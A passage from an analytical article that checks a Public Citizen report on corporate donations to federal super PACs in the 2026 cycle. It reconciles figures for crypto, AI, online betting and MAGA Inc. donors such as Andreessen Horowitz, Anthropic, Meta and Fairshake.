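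The money probably came from the firm. Reuters found in federal records that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given only about $4 million of their own money in the cycle, mostly to MAGA Inc. If the $11.9 million gifts had been personal, each man's total would have been far higher. Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) and Moore's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Set up to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (2026) also attribute $24 million to the firm.

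The smaller gifts that Fairshake's affiliates received on the same day also appear to have been recorded in two ways. Citation Needed lists two $50,000 gifts each from Andreessen and Horowitz, while Follow the Crypto, an older tracker that White also built, lists a $100,000 gift from Andreessen Horowitz on that date. The pattern also appears in the previous cycle, for which LittleSis lists $33.5 million to Fairshake from each founder and nothing from the firm.

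It isn't clear why Claypool left out the Fairshake gift. He doesn't say how he treated partnerships, and he may have had a reason to exclude it. But he uses "corporation" for businesses of any legal form, and he counted the same firm's gift to Leading the Future. His method should include the Fairshake gift too, unless it came from the founders' personal money.

### What the $135 million contains

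Claypool writes that companies supplied 60% of the $135 million in contributions that Fairshake received in the cycle, but the remaining $52 million did not come from individuals or other groups. Duong puts contributions to Fairshake at $106.2 million through March 31. Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and the smaller company that gave $1 million account for almost all of that.

The $135 million is apparently Fairshake's total receipts, which include money other than contributions made during the cycle, such as interest. Fairshake earned $2.7 million in interest in the first five months of 2026, which was practically all of its receipts for the period. But interest at that rate can't account for a gap of about $29 million.

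Bitcoin might account for most of the gap. Citation Needed lists Coinbase's December 2024 gift as about 236 bitcoins, worth $23 million at the time. If Fairshake sold them in 2025, the proceeds would have appeared as new receipts even though the gift was made the year before. The tracker also lists two entries from May 2025, labeled "Coinbase Commerce (Exchange)" and totaling $8.2 million, which could be payments from such a sale. Neither Claypool's figure for Coinbase nor White's includes them. Moore reports that Fairshake received $73.8 million in the second half of 2025, about $17 million more than its three main donors gave in those months.

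Fairshake's bank balance also fits this explanation. White says the committee had $64 million left over from the 2024 cycle. Adding $106 million in new contributions gives $170 million, yet it began 2026 with $191 million after paying its 2025 expenses. At least $21 million must therefore have come from something other than new contributions. A bitcoin sale plus interest would be about the right amount, but this is an inference.

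The 60% figure is therefore misleading, whatever the source of the extra money. Companies provided nearly all of the contributions to Fairshake, and Reuters describes the committee's finances the same way. The apparent error weakens Claypool's argument, because it makes Fairshake look less dependent on companies than it is.

### What the gap does to the total

Adding Andreessen Horowitz's $23.8 million to the $517 million would bring the total to about $541 million, an increase of less than 5%. Adding all $47 million would overstate the total, because $23 million of it belongs to the previous cycle.

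The effect on the crypto industry's share depends on how Claypool classifies the firm. His $60 million for Big Tech and AI includes the firm's gifts to Leading the Future. If he kept all the firm's money in that category, the crypto figure would stay at $189 million. If he classified the gift by the committee that received it, crypto would rise to about $213 million, or 39% of the new total. Fairshake would then have received about $106 million from companies, more than the $87.5 million that went to the three committees he labels Republican. The apparent shift of most crypto money toward Republican committees would disappear, although $87.5 million would still be a large sum for an industry known for backing both parties.

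The effect of a correction on the comparison with 2024 is less obvious. If the 2024 total of $461 million already includes Andreessen Horowitz's gifts, adding the missing money to 2026 would widen 2026's lead from 12% to 17%. If the 2024 total also leaves them out, it is too low by $67 million, the amount LittleSis lists under the two founders' names. Correcting both cycles would give about $528 million for 2024 and $541 million for 2026, reducing 2026's lead to 2%.

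There is some reason to suspect the second case. Claypool says that crypto companies gave more than $170 million in the 2024 cycle, a little over a third of all corporate money. Coinbase, Ripple and the trading firm Jump Crypto gave Fairshake a combined $163.5 million, according to LittleSis, so he could have reached $170 million without counting Andreessen Horowitz. Adding that firm's $67 million would bring the gifts to Fairshake alone to about $230 million, far above his figure for the whole industry. OpenSecrets supplied the 2024 data, and its list of corporate donors for that cycle would settle the question. The claim that companies had already passed the 2024 record by March 31 probably holds, but the margin could be much smaller than 12%.

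## AI companies' money inside and outside the count

AI and Big Tech companies gave $60 million of the $517 million, or about 12%. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also helps fund Fairshake, supplied 86% of that $60 million. It gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates it considers pro-AI, and $1.65 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund.

The largest other gift that Claypool names is $5 million to MAGA Inc. from Tools for Humanity, the company behind Sam Altman's eye-scanning project. He labels the company "AI / Crypto" but seems to have counted the gift under AI, because his $6 million figure for AI and Big Tech gifts to MAGA Inc. matches this gift plus $1 million from the tech company RapidX Labs. Moving Tools for Humanity to crypto would lower the overall AI figure to $55 million.

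Claypool names no gift from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta to a federal super PAC. Some of these companies and their executives put large sums into politics during the cycle, but in ways that his rules exclude.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a planned $100 million network. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and align with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), its stated mission is to fight policies that would hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or delay AI's benefits. It also opposes politicians who support such policies, and it wants national standards for AI.

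Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, describes the same goal more critically, as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. Whether a national standard would weaken protection depends on what Congress puts in it.

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the super PAC. Vlasto, who also helps lead Fairshake, worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign. The network also follows Fairshake's structure, with one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission). Late in the campaign it added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. A dark money nonprofit called Build American AI runs issue campaigns.

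The lead committee collects most of the money and passes much of it on. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $5 million each to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It sent the two affiliates another $10 million each in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The transfers don't inflate Claypool's total, because he counts only what companies give. But he counts the money sent to Florida as federal even though it ended up in state politics, which is a smaller version of the problem with FanDuel's gifts.

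Claypool correctly says that companies supplied two-thirds of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future had received. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million of the rest, and everyone else gave about $100,000. Nearly all of the lead committee's money came from one firm and one couple.

Andreessen Horowitz gave its $50 million in two equal installments, in August 2025 and February 2026. Citation Needed lists the money under the founders' names, as it does the firm's gift to Fairshake, but Claypool was right to count it as the firm's. Counting the gifts as personal would cut the AI category from $60 million to $10 million and the total for all companies to about $467 million, only $6 million above the 2024 figure.

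The network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, but Citation Needed could find only $80.8 million in the super PACs' receipts, even late in the campaign. Money for the nonprofit and pledges could each explain part of the gap, and at least one large pledge was never paid. Claypool used the filings, which are the safer source.

Some of the money is also hard to trace after it leaves the network. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. The allegation doesn't affect Claypool's count, which depends on who gave the money, not on what the committee did with it.

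Citation Needed traced $37.3 million of the network's spending on federal races. Half of it supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats, while none opposed Republicans. The negative spending was one-sided because essentially all of it targeted one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a New York Democratic primary, where his loss would mean a win for another Democrat.

### The Brockmans and OpenAI

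The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future. Their $50 million is almost as much as the total for the AI and Big Tech category, but Claypool leaves out their donations because the couple gave their own money.

According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Leading the Future had said that the couple would give it $50 million in all, but the second half, due in early 2026, didn't arrive. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message, which the New York Times later obtained, that he had no plans to give more at that time. He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. Some employees had criticized the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival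 super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

On June 1, OpenAI had published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The company said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any insight into its operations. In February, it had told employees that it would not fund super PACs or political nonprofits. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said this was because the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

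There is some evidence both for and against this separation. Claypool cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Lehane were both involved in starting Leading the Future, which makes the separation look less complete than the statement suggests. The report and the statement can both be true, since people can help start a group without directing it afterward. OpenAI's stated policy also differs from the super PAC's. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Leading the Future spent much of the year trying to prevent state rules.

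### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. Claypool's report came out between the two gifts and mentions only the first, which he says "does not yet appear in FEC disclosures." The word "yet" is a little misleading, because a gift to a nonprofit might never have appeared there. If Public First Action passed money to a super PAC, the filings would normally list the nonprofit as the donor.

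Public First Action works with two super PACs, one for each party (Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026)). The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organizers told Axios that the surge was a reaction to spending by pro-AI super PACs against candidates who favored regulation (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). By August it had raised $100 million, and a spokesman told Reuters that about half of its funds go toward elections through the two aligned committees. He would not name the other donors.

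Accounts differ on what Anthropic's money may pay for. Anthropic (2026) said in July that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." Its February announcement did not mention that restriction. It described public education and a lack of organized efforts to mobilize "people and politicians" who understood the stakes. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported at the time that the company would spend the money to back candidates. The restriction may still have been in the gift agreement from the start.

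Public First Action's finances are consistent with the restriction on Anthropic's $40 million gift. If the group raised $100 million and spends half on elections, the about $60 million from other donors is enough to cover that spending. But a restricted gift can still help a group's election work indirectly. Without Anthropic's money, Public First Action would have had to pay for its educational work out of the other $60 million or do less of it.

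Claypool's total also excludes two smaller sources of money connected with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that had raised $3.9 million by August. Employees can give to AnthroPAC, the company's traditional corporate PAC.

### Meta's state super PACs

Meta gave $65 million to super PACs that work on state elections. That is more than the $60 million Claypool counts for all AI and Big Tech companies, and he mentions it only as an example of what his total leaves out. Reuters reported that the money went to four committees, which back candidates from both parties in California, Texas, Illinois and other states.

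The stated aim of one of the committees, the American Technology Excellence Project, is to support state candidates who will "defend American tech leadership at home and abroad," according to Futurism's *Influencer Era*. The article interprets this as opposing AI regulation, and Claypool interprets Meta's spending the same way. Meta declined to comment to Reuters.

AI companies have an obvious reason to spend money on state elections, since several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not agreed on a national framework. A count of federal contributions will therefore leave out much of the fight over AI policy.

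### What the two sides want

The two networks disagree mainly about what should happen to state laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to set one national standard. Companies say a growing patchwork of state rules could slow AI development, and the super PAC adds that delay could help China take the lead.

Public First Action also supports a federal framework, but it opposes letting federal law override state laws (preemption) unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's other priorities: requiring AI developers to be more open about how they manage risks, restricting exports of AI chips, and regulating the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

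Both sides therefore accept federal rules in principle. A national standard would help a company that sells one product nationwide if states pass conflicting laws, because the company may otherwise have to meet the strictest requirement in each. But if Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place, the public loses protections it already has. How people weigh these risks depends largely on what they expect Congress to pass.

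Donors on both sides have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies that would have to comply with state laws. Anthropic's critics could say that a well-funded developer can afford rules that would burden smaller competitors. Anthropic denies that it aims to burden them, saying that transparency rules should cover only the companies developing the most powerful models and that regulation would mean more scrutiny of its own work. These interests are a reason to examine both sides' arguments closely, but they don't show which policy is better.

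The table lists the main AI-related gifts. The policy aims shown are those of the recipients, and a donor may have had other reasons for giving.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Recipient's policy aim | In the $517 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | One national AI standard instead of state-by-state rules | Yes |
| Tools for Humanity | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Supports President Trump; no specific AI aim | Yes |
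| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | One national AI standard instead of state-by-state rules | No, personal money |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Supports President Trump; no specific AI aim | No, personal money |
| Meta | Four state-level super PACs | $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the tech industry | No, state committees |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | More AI regulation; keep state laws unless federal safeguards are stronger | No, nonprofit |
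| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | More AI regulation | No, personal money |

Claypool counted $55 million of the gifts and left out $156 million, nearly three times as much. Anthropic made its second gift after March 31, which accounts for some of the difference, but his rules would have excluded that gift on any date.

Claypool's rules also exclude all of the money in the table that went to the side favoring more regulation. He did not single out that side, and he also excludes larger sums from Meta and the Brockmans. But anyone who relied on the $517 million alone would see AI companies' money supporting only one side of the dispute.

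### Three totals for Andreessen Horowitz

Claypool ranks Andreessen Horowitz first among donors from the crypto, tech and betting industries, at $51.65 million. Reuters found that the firm had given more than $81 million. Claypool also cites a New York Times total of $115.5 million for the firm and its founders combined. All three totals are for the same election cycle, but they differ in whose gifts they include and when the cycle starts.

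Claypool apparently left out a $23.8 million gift to Fairshake, which accounts for most of the gap between his figure and Reuters'. Adding it brings his figure to about $75.5 million, still some $5.5 million below Reuters'.

Gifts to MAGA Inc. could explain much of the remainder. The firm and its founders together gave that committee $12 million, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, which summarizes the Times analysis. Reuters put each founder's personal giving to all recipients at about $4 million, so at least $4 million of the $12 million probably came from the firm. Yet Andreessen Horowitz is not on Claypool's list of MAGA Inc.'s ten largest corporate donors, the smallest of which gave $2.1 million. If the committee's filings attributed the firm's money to the founders, Claypool could have missed it for the same reason he may have missed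 the Fairshake gift.

The Times total is higher partly because it includes the founders' personal gifts, as Latin Times explains. A larger part of the difference comes from which gifts are counted toward the 2026 cycle. The Times counted $47.5 million to Fairshake, about twice what Reuters found. According to Coinlive, the total includes more than $23 million that the firm gave to crypto super PACs on November 6, 2024, the day after the presidential election. DailyCoin's *a16z crypto Donates Over $23M to Fairshake and Affiliated PACs* described the gift as money for the 2026 midterms. Under the FEC's calendar, it belongs to the 2024 cycle, as does the bitcoin that Coinbase gave the following month.

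The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are an estimate of how the three totals fit together.

| Gifts | Claypool | Reuters | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Leading the Future | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| To Fairshake, December 2025 | 0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| To Fairshake, November 2024 | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |
| To the Congressional Leadership Fund | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Founders' personal gifts | 0 | 0 | About 8 |
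| Other, probably including the firm's gifts to MAGA Inc. | 0 | About 5.5 | About 8.4 |
| **Total** | **51.65** | **More than 81** | **115.5** |

A few million dollars remain unexplained. New gifts in the spring and summer are unlikely to account for them, because the Times total hardly changed after May. A later version of the analysis, reprinted in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), put the firm and its founders at $115.3 million at the end of August, still more than any other donor.

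Reuters' $81 million is the best figure for the firm alone on the FEC's calendar. The Times total covers what the firm and its founders had given since the last presidential election. It is useful for comparing them with families such as the Soroses, but it isn't comparable with Claypool's $517 million, which excludes personal gifts and anything given in 2024.

The November gift also affects how fast the giving seems to have grown. Coinlive compares the $115 million with about $63 million in the previous cycle, an increase of more than 80%. The $63 million presumably leaves out the November gift. If so, counting that gift in the 2024 cycle instead would bring the totals to about $87 million for 2024 and $92 million for 2026. The firm and its founders would then have given only slightly more than before, although the 2026 cycle still had months to run.

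### Estimates of all AI political money

In September, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, three times Claypool's $60 million. The count covers gifts to dark money groups and to super PACs tied to the industry. It is larger mainly because it includes gifts from individuals and gifts to nonprofits. It also covers several more months, including when Anthropic gave its second $20 million.

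Four of the sums in the table of gifts add up to exactly $180 million: Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million and the Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future, Anthropic's $40 million, and Meta's $65 million. The center may have reached its total this way, though other combinations are possible. It names OpenAI among the donors, which seems to conflict with the company's statements that it funds neither super PACs nor political nonprofits. OpenAI's executives have given, and the center may be counting their gifts as the company's.

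The Washington Post counted a similar amount, more than $185 million from major AI players, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. The similar totals are only limited confirmation, because the two counts may include different gifts. Adding or dropping the Brockmans' $25 million for MAGA Inc., for example, would change either total by about 14%.

*Tech Influence Watch*, White's tracker, listed a much larger number, $526.6 million, in October. It is close to Claypool's $517 million only by coincidence. White's figure covers only the crypto and AI industries and includes gifts from people associated with those companies, even gifts made directly to candidates, whereas Claypool's covers companies in every industry and no individuals. White also warns against adding together donors' gifts, committees' receipts and committees' spending, because these are the same dollars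 at different stages.

The right total depends on the question. Claypool's $60 million is the closest measure of how much AI companies gave from their own funds to federal super PACs, though most of it came from an investor in AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million is a better guide to the industry's political weight, but it includes donors who backed opposing policies. In the New York primary where Bores ran, for instance, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him.

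### How far AI money drove the record

Without the $60 million from AI and Big Tech, companies would have given about $457 million by March 31, some $4 million less than the $461 million they gave in the whole 2024 cycle. In Public Citizen's count, the total is a record only because of that money. But companies still had nine months of the cycle left, so they would almost certainly have broken the record anyway. Adding Andreessen Horowitz's missing gift to Fairshake would also have put the total past $461 million without any AI money, unless the 2024 figure needs a similar correction.

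AI accounts for less of the increase since the 2022 cycle. Companies gave $333 million more than they did in that cycle, and AI and Big Tech could account for at most 18% of the increase, assuming they gave nothing in 2022. Crypto companies gave more than three times as much as AI and Big Tech companies.

It is also doubtful that most of the AI money was new to politics. Andreessen Horowitz gave Fairshake about $67 million in the 2024 cycle, including the gift from that November. In the 2026 cycle it gave $50 million to Leading the Future and $23.8 million to Fairshake, or about $74 million. Its total giving to the two industries' super PACs rose by only about $7 million, but roughly two-thirds of the money now went to AI instead of crypto. Without Leading the Future, some of that $50 million might have gone to Fairshake, and Claypool's total could have been nearly as high.

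Apart from Andreessen Horowitz, AI and Big Tech companies gave about $8 million by Claypool's count, less than 2% of the $517 million.

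## Online betting, MAGA Inc. and the rest of the total

Online betting companies gave $45.6 million by March 31, about 9% of the $517 million. All but $2.6 million of that went to their own super PAC, Win for America. Its only donors were FanDuel and DraftKings, which gave $19.5 million each, and Fanatics, which gave $4 million.

FanDuel and DraftKings seem to have agreed to fund Win for America equally. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 shows that each gave $6.5 million in January, $6 million in February and $5 million in March, with the March gifts made a day apart. FanDuel also gave $2 million on January 9, matching what DraftKings had given in November.

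### From Win for America to state races

By the end of March, Win for America had passed $26.1 million to American Conservative Fund, which supports Republicans, and $7.25 million to American Future, which supports Democrats. Fairshake uses the same two-party structure, but Win for America's money went to different elections. Win for America reported no independent expenditures in federal races that quarter.

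Neither did American Conservative Fund. Its filing shows that all its income for the quarter came from Win for America and that it paid out $22.5 million. It listed $18.9 million of that under headings that begin "non federal," including advertising, mail, canvassing and $3 million for the group Texas Conservative Fund. Another $3 million went to Win for Pennsylvania, which is also a federal committee but spent money on a state senate primary. The remaining $0.6 million was overhead.

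State legislatures matter more to these companies than Congress does. Adkins and Scribner (2026), in *Why sportsbooks are pouring $80 million into the midterms*, explain that states have decided whether to allow sports betting since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that restricted them. Sports betting is now legal in 39 states. Legislatures also set the tax rate on betting revenue, which determines how much the companies keep.

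In Georgia, where sports betting is still illegal, the state House rejected a proposal for a referendum on it. Atlanta Civic Circle (2026) reported in May that more than $10.3 million from Win for America had reached the state's legislative races through committees for both parties. Nearly all of the 34 candidates the group supported won their primaries, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, quoted by InGame, judged that the money probably didn't decide most of those races. In Alabama, American Conservative Fund put more than $9.3 million into Republican primaries for state-level offices, more than any other group spent on the elections held on primary day, according to Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, FanDuel Amass Pro-Gambling Wins in Alabama Primary* (2026).

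The best-documented case is in Pennsylvania. *Online sportsbooks bet $136 million on state politics during 2026 midterms* (Legum, 2026) describes how Chris Gebhard, a Republican state senator, helped remove a proposed tax increase on online betting from the state budget. The group Win for Pennsylvania then spent more than $700,000 supporting him and attacking his primary opponent, Clovis Crane, whose campaign raised about $550,000. The television ads praised Gebhard for supporting President Trump and deporting immigrants, and none of the group's online ads mentioned gambling. Gebhard won by 35 points, so he probably didn't need the group's help.

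Win for Pennsylvania doesn't break down its spending by candidate, so Legum worked out the television spending from records that stations file with the Federal Communications Commission. The federal filings name the companies that originally gave the money but show almost nothing about which state politicians benefited from it.

### Does the betting money belong in a federal total?

Claypool describes the total as spending to influence federal elections, which is a poor description of the $43 million for Win for America. Axios' *DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics, Bet365 fund sports gambling super PAC* (2026) reported in April that the group had no plans to spend on federal campaigns, citing two people familiar with the matter. Claypool quotes that article, so he knew the money was unlikely to go to federal campaigns.

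His choice is still defensible as a counting rule. Nobody can be sure where a company's gift to a federal committee will end up, and plans can change. It is also easy to check where a committee registers, whereas counting by intentions would require a judgment about every committee in the data. But the wording is inaccurate and should have been "company gifts to committees that report to the FEC."

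Without the $43 million in betting money, the total would be about $474 million, $13 million more than companies gave in the whole 2024 cycle. But if both cycles' totals omit Andreessen Horowitz's gifts to Fairshake, adding those gifts back and removing the betting money would put the 2026 total as of March 31 about $30 million below the full 2024 total.

### MAGA Inc.'s corporate donors

MAGA Inc. received $120.6 million from companies, more than any industry's super PAC. Fairshake's total would be about $106 million even if it included Andreessen Horowitz's missing gift. Companies supplied 35% of the $342 million MAGA Inc. had raised in the cycle. Most of the rest came from wealthy individuals such as the Brockmans and Diane Hendricks, a Republican donor who gave $25 million.

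Claypool lists every company that gave $1 million or more and assigns each to an industry. Adding up his list gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Industry | Total | Largest donors |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 53.7 | Crypto.com (35), Blockchain.com (5), Gemini (4.4) |
| Fossil fuels | 14.5 | Energy Transfer (12.5) |
| Health products and insurance | 12.5 | Extremity Care and Buco One (7.5), UnitedHealthcare (5) |
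| AI and technology | 7.0 | Tools for Humanity (5) |
| Finance | 6.8 | United Wholesale Mortgage (5.8) |
| Tobacco | 5.0 | RAI Services, part of Reynolds American (3) |
| Firearms, real estate and private prisons | 5.0 | Alpha Foxtrot (2) |
| Family spending vehicles and unknown | 4.5 | EWB Services (1.5) |
| Food and agriculture | 4.0 | Florida Crystals (2) |
| **Total** | **113.0** | |

Some of the labels are doubtful. Claypool lists Marathon Digital, a bitcoin miner, under fossil fuels, perhaps because its name sounds like an oil company's. Moving its $1 million to crypto would barely change either total. The chipmaker AMD also gave $1 million and is the only company on the list labeled "Big Tech / AI." The $6 million Claypool counts from that sector therefore more likely includes Tools for Humanity and AMD than Tools for Humanity and RapidX Labs, which he labels "Tech."

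The table also leaves out personal donations to MAGA Inc. from some companies' leaders. The pipeline company Energy Transfer gave $12.5 million, and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, gave another $12.5 million of his own money, according to Public Citizen's *Trump’s MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List*.

### Why give to a president who isn't running?

Trump wasn't on the ballot in 2026 and can't run for president again, yet no earlier president had raised money on this scale after winning an election. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) found that MAGA Inc. had raised more than five times as much as the groups supporting Joe Biden did in the year after his victory, although Biden could have run again.

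A donor might simply want Republicans to keep control of Congress, which Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) described as the purpose of the money. But a company with that aim could also have given to the super PACs that specialize in House and Senate races. By early February, MAGA Inc. had spent only $1.7 million on elections, all on one special election in Tennessee.

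The president can also help a company in ways that no member of Congress can, because he appoints the heads of agencies that write rules, bring lawsuits and decide what Medicare covers. A large gift to his committee can get his attention, whatever the committee does with the money. *Week 29*, a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, adds that the money gives Trump power over other Republican candidates. By that logic, a company that pleases Trump may also gain goodwill from politicians who depend on him.

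Trump has encouraged donors to see MAGA Inc.'s money as his. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes him as saying of the funds, "This is my money that I control," and notes that the law prohibits such control.

The timing suggests that the companies were more interested in the administration than in the midterms. They gave $73.2 million of the $120.6 million in the first half of 2025, when the new government was setting its policies and the midterms were more than a year away. But early money is useful to any campaign, and MAGA Inc.'s post-election filing shows that it paid out $471 million in 2026 and had only $3.5 million left on November 23. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* puts its reported outside spending for or against House and Senate candidates at $44.1 million for the cycle. The rest may have gone to other committees or to advertising that didn't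 openly support or oppose a candidate.

### Gifts and government decisions

Several companies gave to MAGA Inc. shortly before the administration did something that helped them. No case shows that the gift caused the decision. Crosby and Sims, who collected many of the examples, acknowledge this but argue that the cases together form a pattern.

Extremity Care sells "skin substitutes," expensive wound coverings that Medicare pays for. It gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on February 24, 2025. Six days later Trump publicly criticized a pending rule that would have stopped Medicare from covering the company's products. On April 11 the government delayed the rule until at least January 2026. Popular Information's *Days after $5 million donation to MAGA Inc* reported that MAGA Inc. didn't disclose the gift until July 31, so the public could not have connected these events at the time.

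There is another explanation for the delay. The administration had already postponed the rule once under a general freeze on new regulations, and the Medicare agency, CMS, said it needed time to review its coverage policies. The government withdrew the coverage limits in December, which helped the industry, but imposed a fixed price on the products from January, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). Manufacturers sued, saying the change had cut their payments by 90% (Bloomberg Government, *Skin Substitute Makers Sue Medicare for Cutting Reimbursement*, 2026). If the $5 million bought anything, it was a temporary reprieve. A company could still find that worth the price, since Extremity Care could keep charging Medicare up to thousands of dollars per square inch for most of 2025.

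The Reynolds American case has the shortest interval between gift and decision. The tobacco company gave $5 million in April 2026, after Claypool's cutoff, so the $3 million in his table doesn't include it. Crosby and Sims report that Trump met its executives at one of his golf courses two days after the gift, and they complained about a ban on fruit-flavored vapes. He called the head of the Food and Drug Administration during the meeting, and within a week Reynolds and other tobacco companies were allowed to sell the flavored vapes. The company clearly asked for the decision and the president clearly acted on the request, but it is less clear whether the gift mattered. The executives might have persuaded him without it, though most companies don't get to complain about a federal rule to the president in person.

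Crypto.com gave $5 million, and 25 days later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sided with the company in a lawsuit. The suit was over whether prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events such as sports games, must obey state gambling laws. The regulator has supported prediction markets in general and has sued several states over them, so its position also helped Crypto.com's competitors. That makes a favor to this one donor less likely, though it doesn't rule out a favor to the industry.

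Other donors had an interest in federal decisions but received no known favor. Energy Transfer was suing the federal pipeline safety regulator to have the agency's in-house enforcement system declared unconstitutional. Public Citizen mentions the lawsuit but doesn't identify a decision in the company's favor. UnitedHealthcare gave its $5 million before Trump's inauguration, and Claypool doesn't connect the gift to a particular policy.

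### The other $223 million

Crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting companies account for $294 million of the total. The remaining 43%, about $223 million, came from all other industries. Claypool says little about this remainder.

Part of the rest went to MAGA Inc. Of the $120.6 million that companies gave the committee, $56.2 million came from crypto and $6 million from AI and Big Tech, so about $58 million came from other companies. The donors in the table account for roughly $53 million of that, led by fossil fuel and health companies. The other $5 million came in gifts of less than $1 million each.

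That leaves about $165 million, nearly a third of the $517 million, which the report doesn't break down by industry or recipient. Claypool doesn't say how much came from banks, drug companies or oil producers, or how much went to each party's side. He names some gifts to the main super PACs for House and Senate races, about $5 million to Republican groups and $2 million to Democratic ones. But these all came from crypto, AI and betting companies, so they are part of the $294 million.

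The FEC's summary tables don't fill the gap, because they give each committee's total receipts without separating companies from other donors. The FEC (2026) reports, for example, that the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, took in $103.5 million in 2025. Companies gave an unknown share of that. It may be less than half, since Issue One found that affiliated nonprofits with undisclosed donors are a large source of money for these committees. The FEC's records list the individual gifts, so someone could produce the breakdown by sorting the donors one at a time.

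The $223 million that industries outside Claypool's four sectors had given by March 31 is some indication of whether ordinary companies were following crypto into politics. It is already more than the $184 million that companies in all industries gave in the 2022 cycle. Without the gifts to MAGA Inc., the remaining $165 million is less than the 2022 total, though nine months of the cycle were still to come. The comparison with 2024 shows even less sign of an increase. Companies outside crypto gave about $290 million in that cycle, and the $223 million is about three-quarters of that. By March 31, the clearest change among these other companies was their willingness to fund the president's committee.

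## What the report means by "corporate supremacist" super PACs

Claypool defines a "corporate supremacist" super PAC as one that puts its business backers' interests above either party or any candidate and is set up to work in both parties' primaries and to support or attack candidates of either party in general elections. Public Citizen's press release contrasts these groups with "most super PACs," implying that those serve a party or a candidate. Claypool's examples are Fairshake for cryptocurrency, Leading the Future for AI and Win for America for online betting.

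### Six super PACs and four tests

The definition amounts to four tests: the committee gets its money from one industry, its stated aim is that industry's preferred policy, it will back or attack candidates of either party, and it is active in both parties' primaries. Claypool doesn't score committees this way, but his figures and the spending records are enough to apply the tests to his three examples and to three other committees that took large sums from crypto companies.

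| Super PAC | Money from one industry | Industry's policy as stated aim | Backs or attacks either party | Active in both parties' primaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Yes | Yes | Yes, but favors Republicans in general elections | Yes |
| Leading the Future | Yes, if an AI executive's own money counts | Yes | Backs both, attacks only Democrats | Yes |
| Win for America | Yes | Yes | Yes, through affiliates | Yes, in state races |
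| Digital Freedom Fund | Yes | Yes | No, Republicans only | No |
| Fellowship PAC | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| MAGA Inc. | No | No | No | No |

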